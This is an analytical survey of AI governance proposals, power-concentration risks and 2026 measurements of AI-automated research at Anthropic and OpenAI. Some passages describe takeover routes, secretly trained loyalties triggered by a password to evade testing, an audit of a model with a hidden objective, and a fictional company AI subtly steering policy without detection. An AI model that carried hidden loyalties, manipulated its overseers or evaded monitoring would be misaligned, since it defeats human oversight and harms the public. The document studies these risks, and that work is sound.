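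Hadshar and Davidson wrote that merging the Western projects could either ease or intensify the race with China. It might give the United States such a large lead that racing became pointless, or it might frighten China into moving faster. Their best guess was that a merger would be bad overall because it would concentrate power, but they were very uncertain.

One reason to lean towards several projects is that companies can merge later, while a single project with a decisive strategic advantage has little reason to split up. But losing control of AI would be at least as hard to reverse as concentrating power in a single project. If racing companies were already close to building AI they could not control, it would be reasonable to accept more concentrated power to stop them.

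### A halt by treaty

MIRI thinks that not even a single project should build superintelligence while nobody knows how to align it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues for a halt, and MIRI's summary of the paper explains why MIRI rejects a national project, light regulation and threats of sabotage. MIRI suggests starting with an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technology needed to stop AI development. Countries could agree to build one before agreeing to use it.

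The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would require approval and monitoring, but smaller ones would not. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would cover new models of that size. People could still use existing AI and develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

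A limit on computing power wouldn't be enough, because better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take fewer than 10^22 in just over four years, and nobody would be monitoring it. After ten years, it would take about 1/59,000 as much computing power as today. The treaty therefore also bans research into more capable general AI. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to keep dangerous AI off ordinary computers.

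They want the halt to last until researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems, which could take decades. They also want it to be worldwide. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead an executive council and pressure countries that refused to join. The first steps would be export controls and sanctions, but members could also disrupt a dangerous project by other means. This brings back the threat of sabotage, but countries would have agreed beforehand on what was forbidden.

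Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies these costs. No nuclear regulator would accept anything like that risk. The argument is strong if a halt would remove most of the danger, but weaker if the treaty would probably collapse after a few years, because countries could then race with more chips than before and less time to prepare.

Scher and colleagues also respond to the worry that the treaty would help authoritarian governments. Without the treaty, they expect perhaps one to ten people to end up controlling superintelligence. That risk is a good reason to accept some government monitoring, but the treaty would still let officials track researchers and decide which ideas they may study. Scher and colleagues suggest transparency, control by several countries and limits on these powers.

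The treaty may already need stricter rules than those drafted in November 2025. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop before AI could do much of AI research, because after that point governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. METR estimates that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, so that point may be close or may have already passed.

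### How verification would work

A treaty or a deal to slow AI development can't last if each side suspects the other of cheating. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes verification as one party's ability to attest to another's actions. For AI, this could mean confirming how a developer trained a model, which safety tests it ran or how much computing power it has.

Inspectors would begin by counting chips. Only a few companies can design or manufacture the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow new ones from the factory to the data centre. They could look for older chips using sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and visits to suspicious sites. The treaty by Scher and colleagues would require anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s to keep them in a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip released in 2022, and 16 of them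 cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The next step is to find out what the chips are doing, because chips that are allowed to run a finished model for customers could instead be training a new one. Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuous physical access, and later use tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) describes a scheme that could reveal less about a company's secrets. Countries would install simple devices in each other's data centres and build a separate data centre that both sides had checked and trusted. For instance, the devices could record samples of the chips' work, and the trusted data centre could repeat the calculations and compare them with what the owner had declared. It would report only whether they matched.

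If 1% of a data centre's recorded work broke the rules, checking 300 random samples of it would give a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. But this works only if the devices record everything and nobody can tamper with them.

Monitoring data centres could miss some violations, such as a researcher working out a better algorithm on a whiteboard, so Scher and colleagues would also use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, which is few enough to monitor. But monitoring them would require each government to let foreigners question some of its most valuable scientists.

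Harack and colleagues think countries could verify compliance with rules for large data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Much of the equipment still has to be built and tested. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends building prototypes, setting up places to test the hardware, and having government and industry jointly build a first fully verifiable data centre.

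Even perfect equipment could not settle whether a model is safe. It might confirm that a company used 10^24 operations and ran the tests it promised, but people would still have to judge whether the tests were good enough and whether a gap in the records was a bookkeeping error or a hidden project. Two governments that distrust each other could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

### Slowing down together

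Plan A combines this kind of verification with continued progress. *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists the plan's authors as Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Ryan Greenblatt, Lifland and Kokotajlo. In their scenario, the United States and China agree in the late 2020s to put nearly all AI chips in data centres that both can audit. Existing companies keep developing AI, but only up to a ceiling that both governments raise at the same time. This delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

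In the mid-2030s, the countries pause AI development when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. They keep it in data centres it can't escape from, with other AI systems watching it, and use it for years of alignment research. They give AI control over the most dangerous decisions, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons, only when they are very confident in its alignment. Elected or appointed leaders continue to make ordinary policy.

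Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why the authors don't want a halt lasting many decades. Arms control agreements often collapse, and better algorithms would eventually make it possible to train dangerous AI on hardware that nobody could monitor. Countries could also hide chips. The authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, so a country with 10 million could hide 150,000, almost 10,000 times as many as the treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow at an unmonitored site.

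The authors calculate that a secret project with the missing chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Hidden chips are less dangerous under Plan A than under a halt, because legal AI keeps improving and gives everyone else better defences. But the legal projects also come much closer to superintelligence than they would under a halt, so a breakdown of the deal could be disastrous.

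For this reason, the plan calls for each side to be able to destroy the data centres built after the deal if the other side starts racing again. It also calls for companies to publish almost everything about how they train AI. This would expose secret loyalties and let competitors catch up, so the world could have many AI companies without the usual pressure to cut corners.

According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, countries would still let their economies double every year, but grow no faster. Only 8% of Americans would still have jobs by 2036 or 2037, and everyone would live on a dividend from the gains. The limit would be necessary because small differences in growth rates compound. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the United States would become about nine times as large relative to China within ten years.

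Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5–20%, and he thought that even then the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15%. Under current conditions, he thought AI would probably turn on people. These estimates are guesses, but they explain why he recommended Plan A even though he compared it to Russian roulette.

The plan covers how to check what each side does in far more detail than how to settle disagreements. In one episode, American and Chinese regulators disagree about whether a new training method is safe, and their presidents shout at and threaten each other until they reach a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that countries would not give a rival power over their economies without rules for settling such disputes. For example, if China came to depend less on AI chips than the United States did, it might gain an advantage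 unrelated to AI safety by destroying both countries' data centres.

One of Plan A's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better proposal and still considered the plan much better than no deal. That is probably true if the deal lasts, but the missing rules also make it less likely that anyone signs it.

Reaching a deal would be difficult even if both the United States and China feared superintelligence. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China would be attracted by access to American research and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to China like an attempt to contain it. Verification wouldn't settle this disagreement over terms, because it only shows whether countries are keeping a deal they have already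 accepted.

Plan A would spread AI among many companies but would give the two governments that set the ceiling enormous power over all of them. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that a government convinced of the danger would leave the companies in private hands. If the government took them over, much of the intended competition would disappear.

The same two governments would be able to see much of what people do with AI. According to the critique, inspectors would have physical access to readable data through optical taps. Companies would promise not to store users' data, but this promise would cover at most 100,000 H100 equivalents. A weaker promise would cover another 100 million, and a further 100 billion could run with no such promise. At those limits, about 99.9% of computing power would have no privacy guarantee, in a world where people relied on AI to run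 businesses and political campaigns.

One author replied that the plan would still work reasonably well with much more private use. Another commenter answered that the governments could agree on a version without the privacy rules, since both would gain power from it. Plan A's safeguards let the governments punish each other for cheating but give citizens no comparable way to punish both.

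## Estimates, safeguards and doubts about seizures of power, late 2025 to 2026

From late 2025, researchers who had worked on AI-enabled coups began to treat them as one cause of a broader outcome, extreme power concentration, in which a very small group controls important political decisions. Citizens could lose control to such a group even without a coup.

*AI-enabled power grabs*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, dealt with deliberate seizures of power, such as a military leader securing the loyalty of military AI, or a politician using surveillance to subdue the opposition. Hadshar, a co-author of the April 2025 coup report, then wrote a broader profile for the organisation, *Extreme power concentration*, which also covers cases where nobody seizes power. She thought "extreme power concentration" was less likely to provoke people than "power grabs". She worried that publicity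 could give ambitious people ideas, or start a scramble in which everyone tries to strike first.

### Ambition or economic pressure

Hadshar divided the causes into power grabs, economic forces and "epistemic interference", meaning anything that stops most people from understanding what is happening and organising against it. The experts she consulted disagreed about which matters most.

She used an invented story to show how the causes could combine. In 2029 a company called Apex AI automates AI research. The American government, afraid of China, puts all the country's AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies bring in most federal tax revenue. The president proposes blocking a merger that would put 60% of American AI computing power under one company, but the council's economic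 models predict collapse and the proposal goes no further. Apex's systems have been promoting the company's interests all along, too subtly for weaker AI to detect. By 2035 the executives have no need to take over openly, though they could.

In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar put more weight on gradual changes than on deliberate coups. In one scenario she described, Americans keep voting, and the candidate who offers the nicest material benefits wins. People accept this because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what everyone else believes.

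It matters which account is right because the remedies differ. Auditors looking for secret loyalties in AI systems would find nothing wrong with a company whose AI openly lobbied for it more effectively than anyone else's could. Taxes and wider ownership would weaken the oligarchs but do little against a president with an obedient robot army. Hadshar thought the causes reinforce one another, since wealth buys political influence and political influence protects wealth. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because almost any increase in inequality or secrecy can count as an early step.

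A country or company might also come to dominate simply by outgrowing everyone else. If a country starts with a quarter of the world economy and its economy doubles relative to the rest of the world's every year, it has 99% of world output after a little over eight years. A company that starts with 1% needs about five years more. Hadshar acknowledged many complications. For example, the leader would have to keep its technology to itself for the whole period, while every other country had a strong reason to steal it. And a country that outgrew the world would concentrate power in a few people only if a few people already ran it or later took it over.

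Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, use a stricter three-part test. AI must help an actor gain power, the actor must use that power to severely disempower most people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest it. The last part separates the problem from ordinary dictatorship, which can end when the dictator dies, generals and officials rebel, or a stronger neighbour defeats the regime. Stead and Hobbs worry that loyal AI could replace the generals and officials, that a self-reinforcing lead in AI could keep the neighbours weak, and that a ruler's values could persist in AI systems after the ruler's death.

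Their definition counts a country as an actor, so it would cover a democracy that dominated the world and gave foreigners no say. Hadshar's definition would cover that democracy only if a handful of people controlled it. An AI project run by a coalition of democracies could therefore count as extreme power concentration under their definition but not hers.

Other readers questioned the distinction between seizures of power by people and seizures by AI. In *New 80k problem profile*, the post announcing her profile, Hadshar noted the complaint that most takeovers would involve both people and AI, so nobody could tell the two kinds apart at the time. Some also thought the distinction unimportant because most of the value of the future would be lost either way. The second complaint is too strong, because people who seize power might at least want other people to live well, while an AI with accidental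 aims might not.

Hadshar considered the hopeful possibility that AI could make everyone so rich that even people with no political power lived better than today's billionaires, and that rulers who could never lose power would have no practical reason to censor or torture anyone. She didn't find this very convincing, because spite and fanaticism would remain, and because people willing to seize power probably have other bad traits. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years, and a regime that needed no workers or soldiers would have even less reason to stop.

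### The 23% estimate

In November 2026 Forethought's newsletter published *Paths to extreme power concentration*, which a writer with the username nonplus posted on the forum LessWrong (nonplus, 2026). The post gives a total probability of roughly 23% that control of the future will fall to a group of fewer than 25 people. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend.

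Heads of government are involved in more than half of this risk. The two most likely routes are an autocracy getting ahead of the democracies in AI and the head of a democratic government allying with a leading AI company. The routes involving a company leader add up to only about 8%, mainly because a company's own government would probably notice its growing power and could step in.

Under the 25-person limit, the committee of 10 to 20 people in the better ending of *AI 2027* would count as extreme power concentration if it kept control, even though the 2028 election stays mostly fair. A military junta of 30 would not count. Any limit produces odd cases like these, but they show that the figure measures how few people rule and leaves out how badly they treat everyone else.

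The 23% applies only if both assumptions hold. Suppose someone gives superintelligence an 80% chance of arriving this century, and alignment a 50% chance of being solved if superintelligence arrives. The worlds nonplus describes would then add about 9 percentage points to that person's overall estimate. Worlds where alignment was only partly solved could add more, since plotters might wrongly trust their AI. Davidson's guess of about 10% is not comparable with these figures, because it was for an AI-enabled coup in the United States, and the winner might still face powerful rivals abroad.

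To reach the total, nonplus divided the danger into separate routes, described how each would happen and the obstacles to it, and gave each a probability. Some of the figures are gut estimates, and others come from a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a guess into parts can expose inconsistencies and show readers where they disagree, but it doesn't add evidence.

Small changes in such inputs can also have large effects. A route that requires four steps, each with a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, has about a 6% chance overall. If each step has a 60% chance, the overall chance is about 13%. Nobody can reliably tell a 50% chance from a 60% chance for an event that has never happened, which is one reason to take nonplus's wide ranges seriously. Other guesses are far apart too. The LessWrong post *Concentration risk is probably more important than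 alignment* puts the chance that the present course leads to stable autocracy by default at more than 50%.

The ranking of the routes is more useful than the total because it rests on comparing who has which powers. Davidson and colleagues had similarly argued that heads of government can openly demand loyal AI, while company leaders must hide what they are doing. The reason nonplus gives for thinking companies less dangerous is that governments can stop them, but this fails when the head of government is the company's partner. A president could supply legal authority and troops, and the company could supply AI that no other branch of government had.

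Hadshar had warned that more government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power and easier for officials to do so. If most of the risk comes from heads of government, a regulator that reports only to the president would protect against a company seizing power but might help the president, the more likely threat, to do so. Requiring the regulator to report to the legislature and the courts as well would reduce that danger, but it would also slow decisions and lead to more leaks.

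### Whether rulers can automate their subordinates

Most of these routes require a ruler who can do without human helpers. In *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier disputed that a ruler could do this. Gunitsky (2026) explains in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, his summary of the article, that dictators have always had to choose between loyalty and competence. The general who wins wars is also best placed to stage a coup, so dictators tend to appoint mediocre people and govern badly as a result.

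It seems they could use AI to solve this problem either by watching their subordinates more closely or by replacing them. China tried closer monitoring with a system called Zero Trust, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzlement and nepotism. Officials resisted being monitored, and local governments began to abandon the system in 2019. Plans to replace officials are more recent. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could do the work of half the country's officials, and in 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years.

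Gunitsky and Schneier think such plans will replace one kind of dependence with another, because the ruler will need engineers to build, maintain and retrain the AI and can't judge whether they do this honestly. The engineers decide which threats the ruler hears about and in what form. During a revolt they could delay reports by a few hours or let a recognition system fail, and the ruler might never find out why. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers digital praetorians, after the Roman guard that was supposed to protect emperors and ended up auctioning the throne.

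Russia's behaviour suggests that rulers already feel this dependence. When IT specialists fled after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government offered tech workers conscription deferments and subsidised mortgages, and exempted their firms from taxes. It had to keep many more engineers than it needed, because it couldn't know in advance which ones would be essential.

Most autocracies will also have to rent their AI from abroad. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the giant data centre in Abu Dhabi central to the Emirates' plans, so the government there will partly depend on Washington. In June 2026 an American export order led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for everyone until the end of the month. Gunitsky points out that rulers have long used foreign guards to protect against coups, since such guards have no local faction to join. But another government could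 cut off all of a ruler's rented AI overnight, which it could not have done with a Byzantine emperor's foreign guards.

The main reply is that AI may not need engineers for long. Gunitsky limits his claim to the foreseeable future, and mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that AI systems would soon run themselves. Davidson and colleagues assume AI that outperforms the best human experts at such work, and a system like that could maintain and check other systems. A ruler would still have to trust it, which is hard if the engineers built the first version. Gunitsky and Schneier's argument is therefore strongest for the years when AI can replace clerks and censors but not yet the people who build it.

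Even in those years, the argument is about who would rule, so other people can take little comfort from it. The Praetorian Guard replaced emperors with other emperors. If a dozen engineers gained control over a dictator's surveillance system, power would move to them but be no less concentrated. Dependence on foreign AI likewise protects the world from small autocracies by giving more power to the countries that supply them. It does little to stop an autocracy that overtakes the democracies with its own AI. Private companies build China's leading models, which gives them some leverage, but the Chinese state has power over them.

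### AI in the hands of citizens

AI could also help people resist. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, a collection of essays for the Carnegie Endowment, say technology helps both governments and the people resisting them. It lets security forces search messages, bank records and drone footage much faster than people could, and falling prices mean poorer governments can afford this too. The average score on their measure of digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and scores also rose in countries with little repression, such as the United States and Italy. They consider AI a big factor, though the measure also covers internet shutdowns and censorship, which governments can impose without AI.

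On the other side, Feldstein and Joshi point to Hungary, where journalists and activists exposed corruption and got around state-controlled media, which helped voters remove a powerful incumbent. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters who organised on social media forced their leaders from office. Page (2026) adds in *AI and democracy* that AI could let any citizen check a politician's claims against the evidence and the politician's earlier statements, which now takes time and expertise.

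These are good examples of governments failing to control information, but smartphones and social media were mostly responsible for those failures. The outcomes also depended on other people's cooperation. A government that loses an election usually leaves office because officials and soldiers would stop obeying it if it stayed. Protesters can force out a leader when the security forces won't fight for that leader indefinitely. Loyal AI would remove this protection, so past successes are weak evidence about a country whose police and army no longer need people.

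AI advice also helps citizens only if it is honest. Hadshar considered whether AI advisers might subtly favour the companies that built them, either by design or because nobody had thought about how training might bias them. Citizens could compare advisers from several companies, which would protect them well in a competitive market but hardly at all under a single national project. Still, Feldstein and Joshi give a reason to use AI to expose plots early, while exposure still leads to elections, trials or strikes rather than only to a better-informed population.

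### The difficulty of seizing hard power

Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, draws on military experience to argue that seizing military power is much harder than AI safety researchers suppose. He writes about rogue AI overthrowing governments, not coups by people, but some of his reasons apply to both.

Steckler lists three ways AI might seize power: taking over the army's weapons, building its own, or persuading and threatening commanders into standing down. The first would be difficult because the American military has more than 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad, and people operate most of its equipment, which is generally not connected to the internet. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and weapons. He thinks a swarm of AI agents in full control of the internet and the power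 grid could have disabled almost none of it.

The army would first have to replace all this with autonomous machines, and armies replace equipment slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s. The Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks, a 1970s technology, in its nuclear command systems until 2019. Even the drones the military now calls AI-enabled mostly have pilots, and crews have to switch them on or load them onto catapults. Steckler thinks people would become much more alert to the danger during the years the change would take.

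This is a strong reason to doubt that anyone could stage a coup with a robot army in the near term. It also supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect organisations to adopt AI slowly even when the technology is ready. But competition or war could speed up adoption, and an intelligence explosion would give armies more and better weapons to choose from than they have ever had.

Human plotters also have an easier task than rogue AI. They don't have to defeat 2 million troops if most of those troops think the coup has already succeeded, as Singh found in his study of past coups. A head of government doesn't have to take control of the army's equipment, because its operators are already under the government's command. The slow-moving army Steckler describes would be a poor tool for a company leader but a fairly good one for a president, which fits nonplus's ranking.

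Steckler accepts that AI might overcome any single obstacle, but thinks it very unlikely to overcome all of them. If a takeover required five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all five would be about 3%. Someone worried about concentrated power can answer that there are many routes. With ten independent routes of this kind, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 27%. Neither calculation settles much, because the steps and routes are not independent. AI good enough to hack military networks would probably also be good at persuading generals, so success at the first step makes later ones more likely. Similarly, if AI turned out to be weak, most of the routes would fail together.

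### AI that refuses illegal orders

Armies need rules for autonomous systems before buying them, even if they adopt them slowly. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues proposed that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. An agent would refuse an order that violated core parts of constitutional or criminal law, much as a conscientious official would. The paper contrasted such agents with AI henchmen, which would carry out any order.

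Older proposals of this kind would have required programmers to translate statutes into computer code, which is hopeless for a phrase like "unreasonable search". O'Keefe and colleagues pointed out that language models can already read laws and reason about them as written. They also proposed placing legal duties directly on AI agents, which would not need to become legal persons with rights of their own.

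Human subordinates can refuse a ruler's orders, and law-following AI would preserve part of that check if AI replaced them. It would help most against sudden seizures of power, such as arresting legislators or ignoring an election, and less against a leader who changes the law first. Chávez took control of Venezuela over many years, partly by rewriting the rules, and AI that followed each new law would have helped him at every stage. It would constrain the ruler of an autocracy even less, because the law there may already require obedience. The proposal therefore does little to prevent an autocracy from overtaking the democracies, which is one of the two largest routes to concentrated power that nonplus identifies.

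A forum post from a member of the research group EuroSafeAI, also titled *Extreme power concentration*, adds protections that don't depend on a single AI's reading of the law. The author notes that political scientists have mostly studied how rulers protect themselves from coups, and suggests using the same methods to protect institutions from rulers. Two of the suggestions, approval by several parties and AI systems that check one another, resemble those of Davidson and colleagues. Democracies have relied less on dividing their armed forces than on professional norms, widely accepted rules about who is in charge, and many officials with the power to say no, all of which assume that a plotter needs other people's help.

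### Company rules against helping to seize power

AI companies have started to write similar principles into the documents that guide their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, forbids the model from helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, and no instruction can override this. The reason it gives is that people who seized power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands" and to refuse, even if Anthropic asks.

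The constitution suggests judging legitimacy by how someone gains power, whether elections, courts or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they act openly. These criteria would cover cases that a ban on illegal acts would miss. For example, the oligarchs in Hadshar's scenario break no obvious law, but they act in secret and voters cannot remove them.

Applying the criteria is harder, because a model receives one request at a time. An economic forecast that supports a merger looks the same whether it comes from an honest analyst or from someone like the executives of Apex, who gained control through thousands of small nudges. A refusal rule can block an order to arrest judges, but detecting a plan split into harmless-looking tasks would require the usage records that Davidson and colleagues want companies to keep.

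The constitution also covers only the models that Anthropic makes generally available, so specialised models can follow different rules. Someone plotting to seize power would most want a specialised military model or one kept inside the company. The constitution is also a better defence against customers than against Anthropic's own leaders, because the company can rewrite it.

OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Such a promise binds management only if someone enforces it, while a rule trained into a model should work even when managers change their minds. The two protect against different failures, so it would make sense for a company to have both.

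None of these rules helps if someone has secretly trained a model to ignore them on one person's behalf. Ordinary testing is poor at detecting such a secret loyalty. If the loyalty affected the model's behaviour in only one of every million situations, 100,000 random tests would have less than a 10% chance of triggering it. Its designer could make it rarer still, for instance by having it activate only when given a password.

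Auditors do better when they can look inside the model and at its training data. In an experiment that Anthropic published in March 2025, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. But the teams knew there was something to find, and the model was not capable enough to work against them. Such an audit can expose a hidden loyalty, but finding none doesn't prove that the model has none, especially if the people who might have hidden one had better AI than the auditors and controlled which training records the auditors saw.

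## What was measured inside AI companies in 2026

Outsiders depend on AI companies to learn how much AI research is now done by AI, just as auditors looking for a hidden loyalty depend on the records a company lets them see. For years, outsiders relied mainly on theoretical models. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures from their own research teams, and Anthropic let METR study its internal data.

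The figures measure different things. A company can track how much of its code AI writes, how much research work AI completes with little supervision, or how much faster its models improve as a result. AI could write all of a company's code but barely speed up its progress if researchers spent most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

### The share of code that AI writes

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's main codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic counted only the lines it could trace to Claude. Its leaders had publicly put the share at 90% or more, but they also counted scripts and experimental code.

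Most software companies had reported much lower shares. Fortune (2026) noted in January that Microsoft's chief executive had put the figure at about 30% in April 2025, and that a study in *Science* had found a similar share in American code on GitHub.

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and ignores quality. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated from this figure that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done, if the new code is as good as the old and no wordier (Kwa 2026). Some of his colleagues disagreed.

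The assumption about quality is doubtful for the early part of this period. Many people at Anthropic thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by the middle of 2026.

AI also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But no manager would have given anyone four years for that job, so it would be wrong to count the fixes as four years of progress. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) therefore asked people separately how much faster and how much more valuable AI made their work.

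### Research work with little supervision

In September, Anthropic tried to measure how much of its research and development was done by AI. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies report this figure, along with how well they oversee their AI agents and how they divide their computing power.

Anthropic graded its internal AI research and development work on a scale from level 0, with no AI involved, to level 5, with no people involved. At level 4, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the share of work Claude led at level 4 rose from under 1% in February to about 26% in August. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and none of it had reached level 5.

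To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work logs, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into a tree with 378 narrow categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. This method can cover far more work than human graders could, but it relies on Claude to judge how much Claude does. If Claude tends to overlook guidance that people give in conversation, for instance, both copies would probably make the same mistake.

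OpenAI measured its agents' running time and found that by mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in its research division, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI最新内部数据公开！2028年实现全自动AI研究* (2026), another Chinese report. Before June, they ran for less time than the human staff worked. The median researcher used about $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the tenth who used it most used more than $7,000 worth. These totals count work on failed ideas the same as work that leads to a discovery.

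OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI describes this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

In November, OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs finished models. An agent can therefore be useful on a three-day task when a researcher corrects it, and still fail more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks it does alone.

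Judgement about what to try next is harder to measure, and in *AI 2027* an intelligence explosion depends on AI acquiring it. Anthropic found 129 moments at which one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had taken a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude, which was shown how the session had ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But catching a researcher's mistake is easier than matching a good decision. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the separate Claude preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

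Anthropic gave a team of agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

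### From faster work to faster progress

Automating a large share of research can speed it up only modestly. Suppose AI makes 80% of a company's research work ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 28, with 8 for the automated part and 20 for the rest, so it is 3.6 times faster. If the automated part took no time, the project would still be only five times faster. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, which was originally a rule about the speed of computers.

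The 26% figure alone is not enough to estimate how much AI speeds up research. By the same arithmetic, if Claude did that share of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. If AI also doubled the speed of the 64% of the work on which it collaborates, research would go 2.4 times as fast, and most of the gain would come from work that people still lead. These calculations assume that the shares reflect how long the work used to take, which Anthropic's task counts may not.

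At Anthropic, Claude already produces code faster than people can review it, so human review has become a bottleneck. OpenAI warned that its overall progress probably won't keep pace with the growth in its code and experiments.

A speed-up isn't an intelligence explosion either, because an explosion requires the speed-up itself to keep growing.

The simplest way to measure the speed-up is to ask researchers how much faster they work, but people are bad at judging this. The estimate that AI made Anthropic's staff four times as productive came from a March 2026 poll of 130 members of its research teams. They compared their output when using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, and Anthropic suspected that the true gain was somewhat smaller. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had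 also counted one missing answer as a no.

A controlled trial would be more reliable. Researchers would let developers use AI on a random half of their tasks and compare how long the tasks took. But when METR (2026) tried this, between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks, which would mean the trial underestimates the gain.

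### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR then tried to measure the result directly by checking whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. It published its findings on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny's detailed summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time staff. The team worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and interviewed about 15 employees. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

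The team saw data on training methods, computing power, headcount and AI use, along with Anthropic's own forecasts and test scores for unreleased models. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or to the models themselves.

The published evidence rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly scores rose before and since October 2025, and the result depends on how METR calculates it.

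| Calculation | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, using Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for Anthropic | About 2 times, and 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

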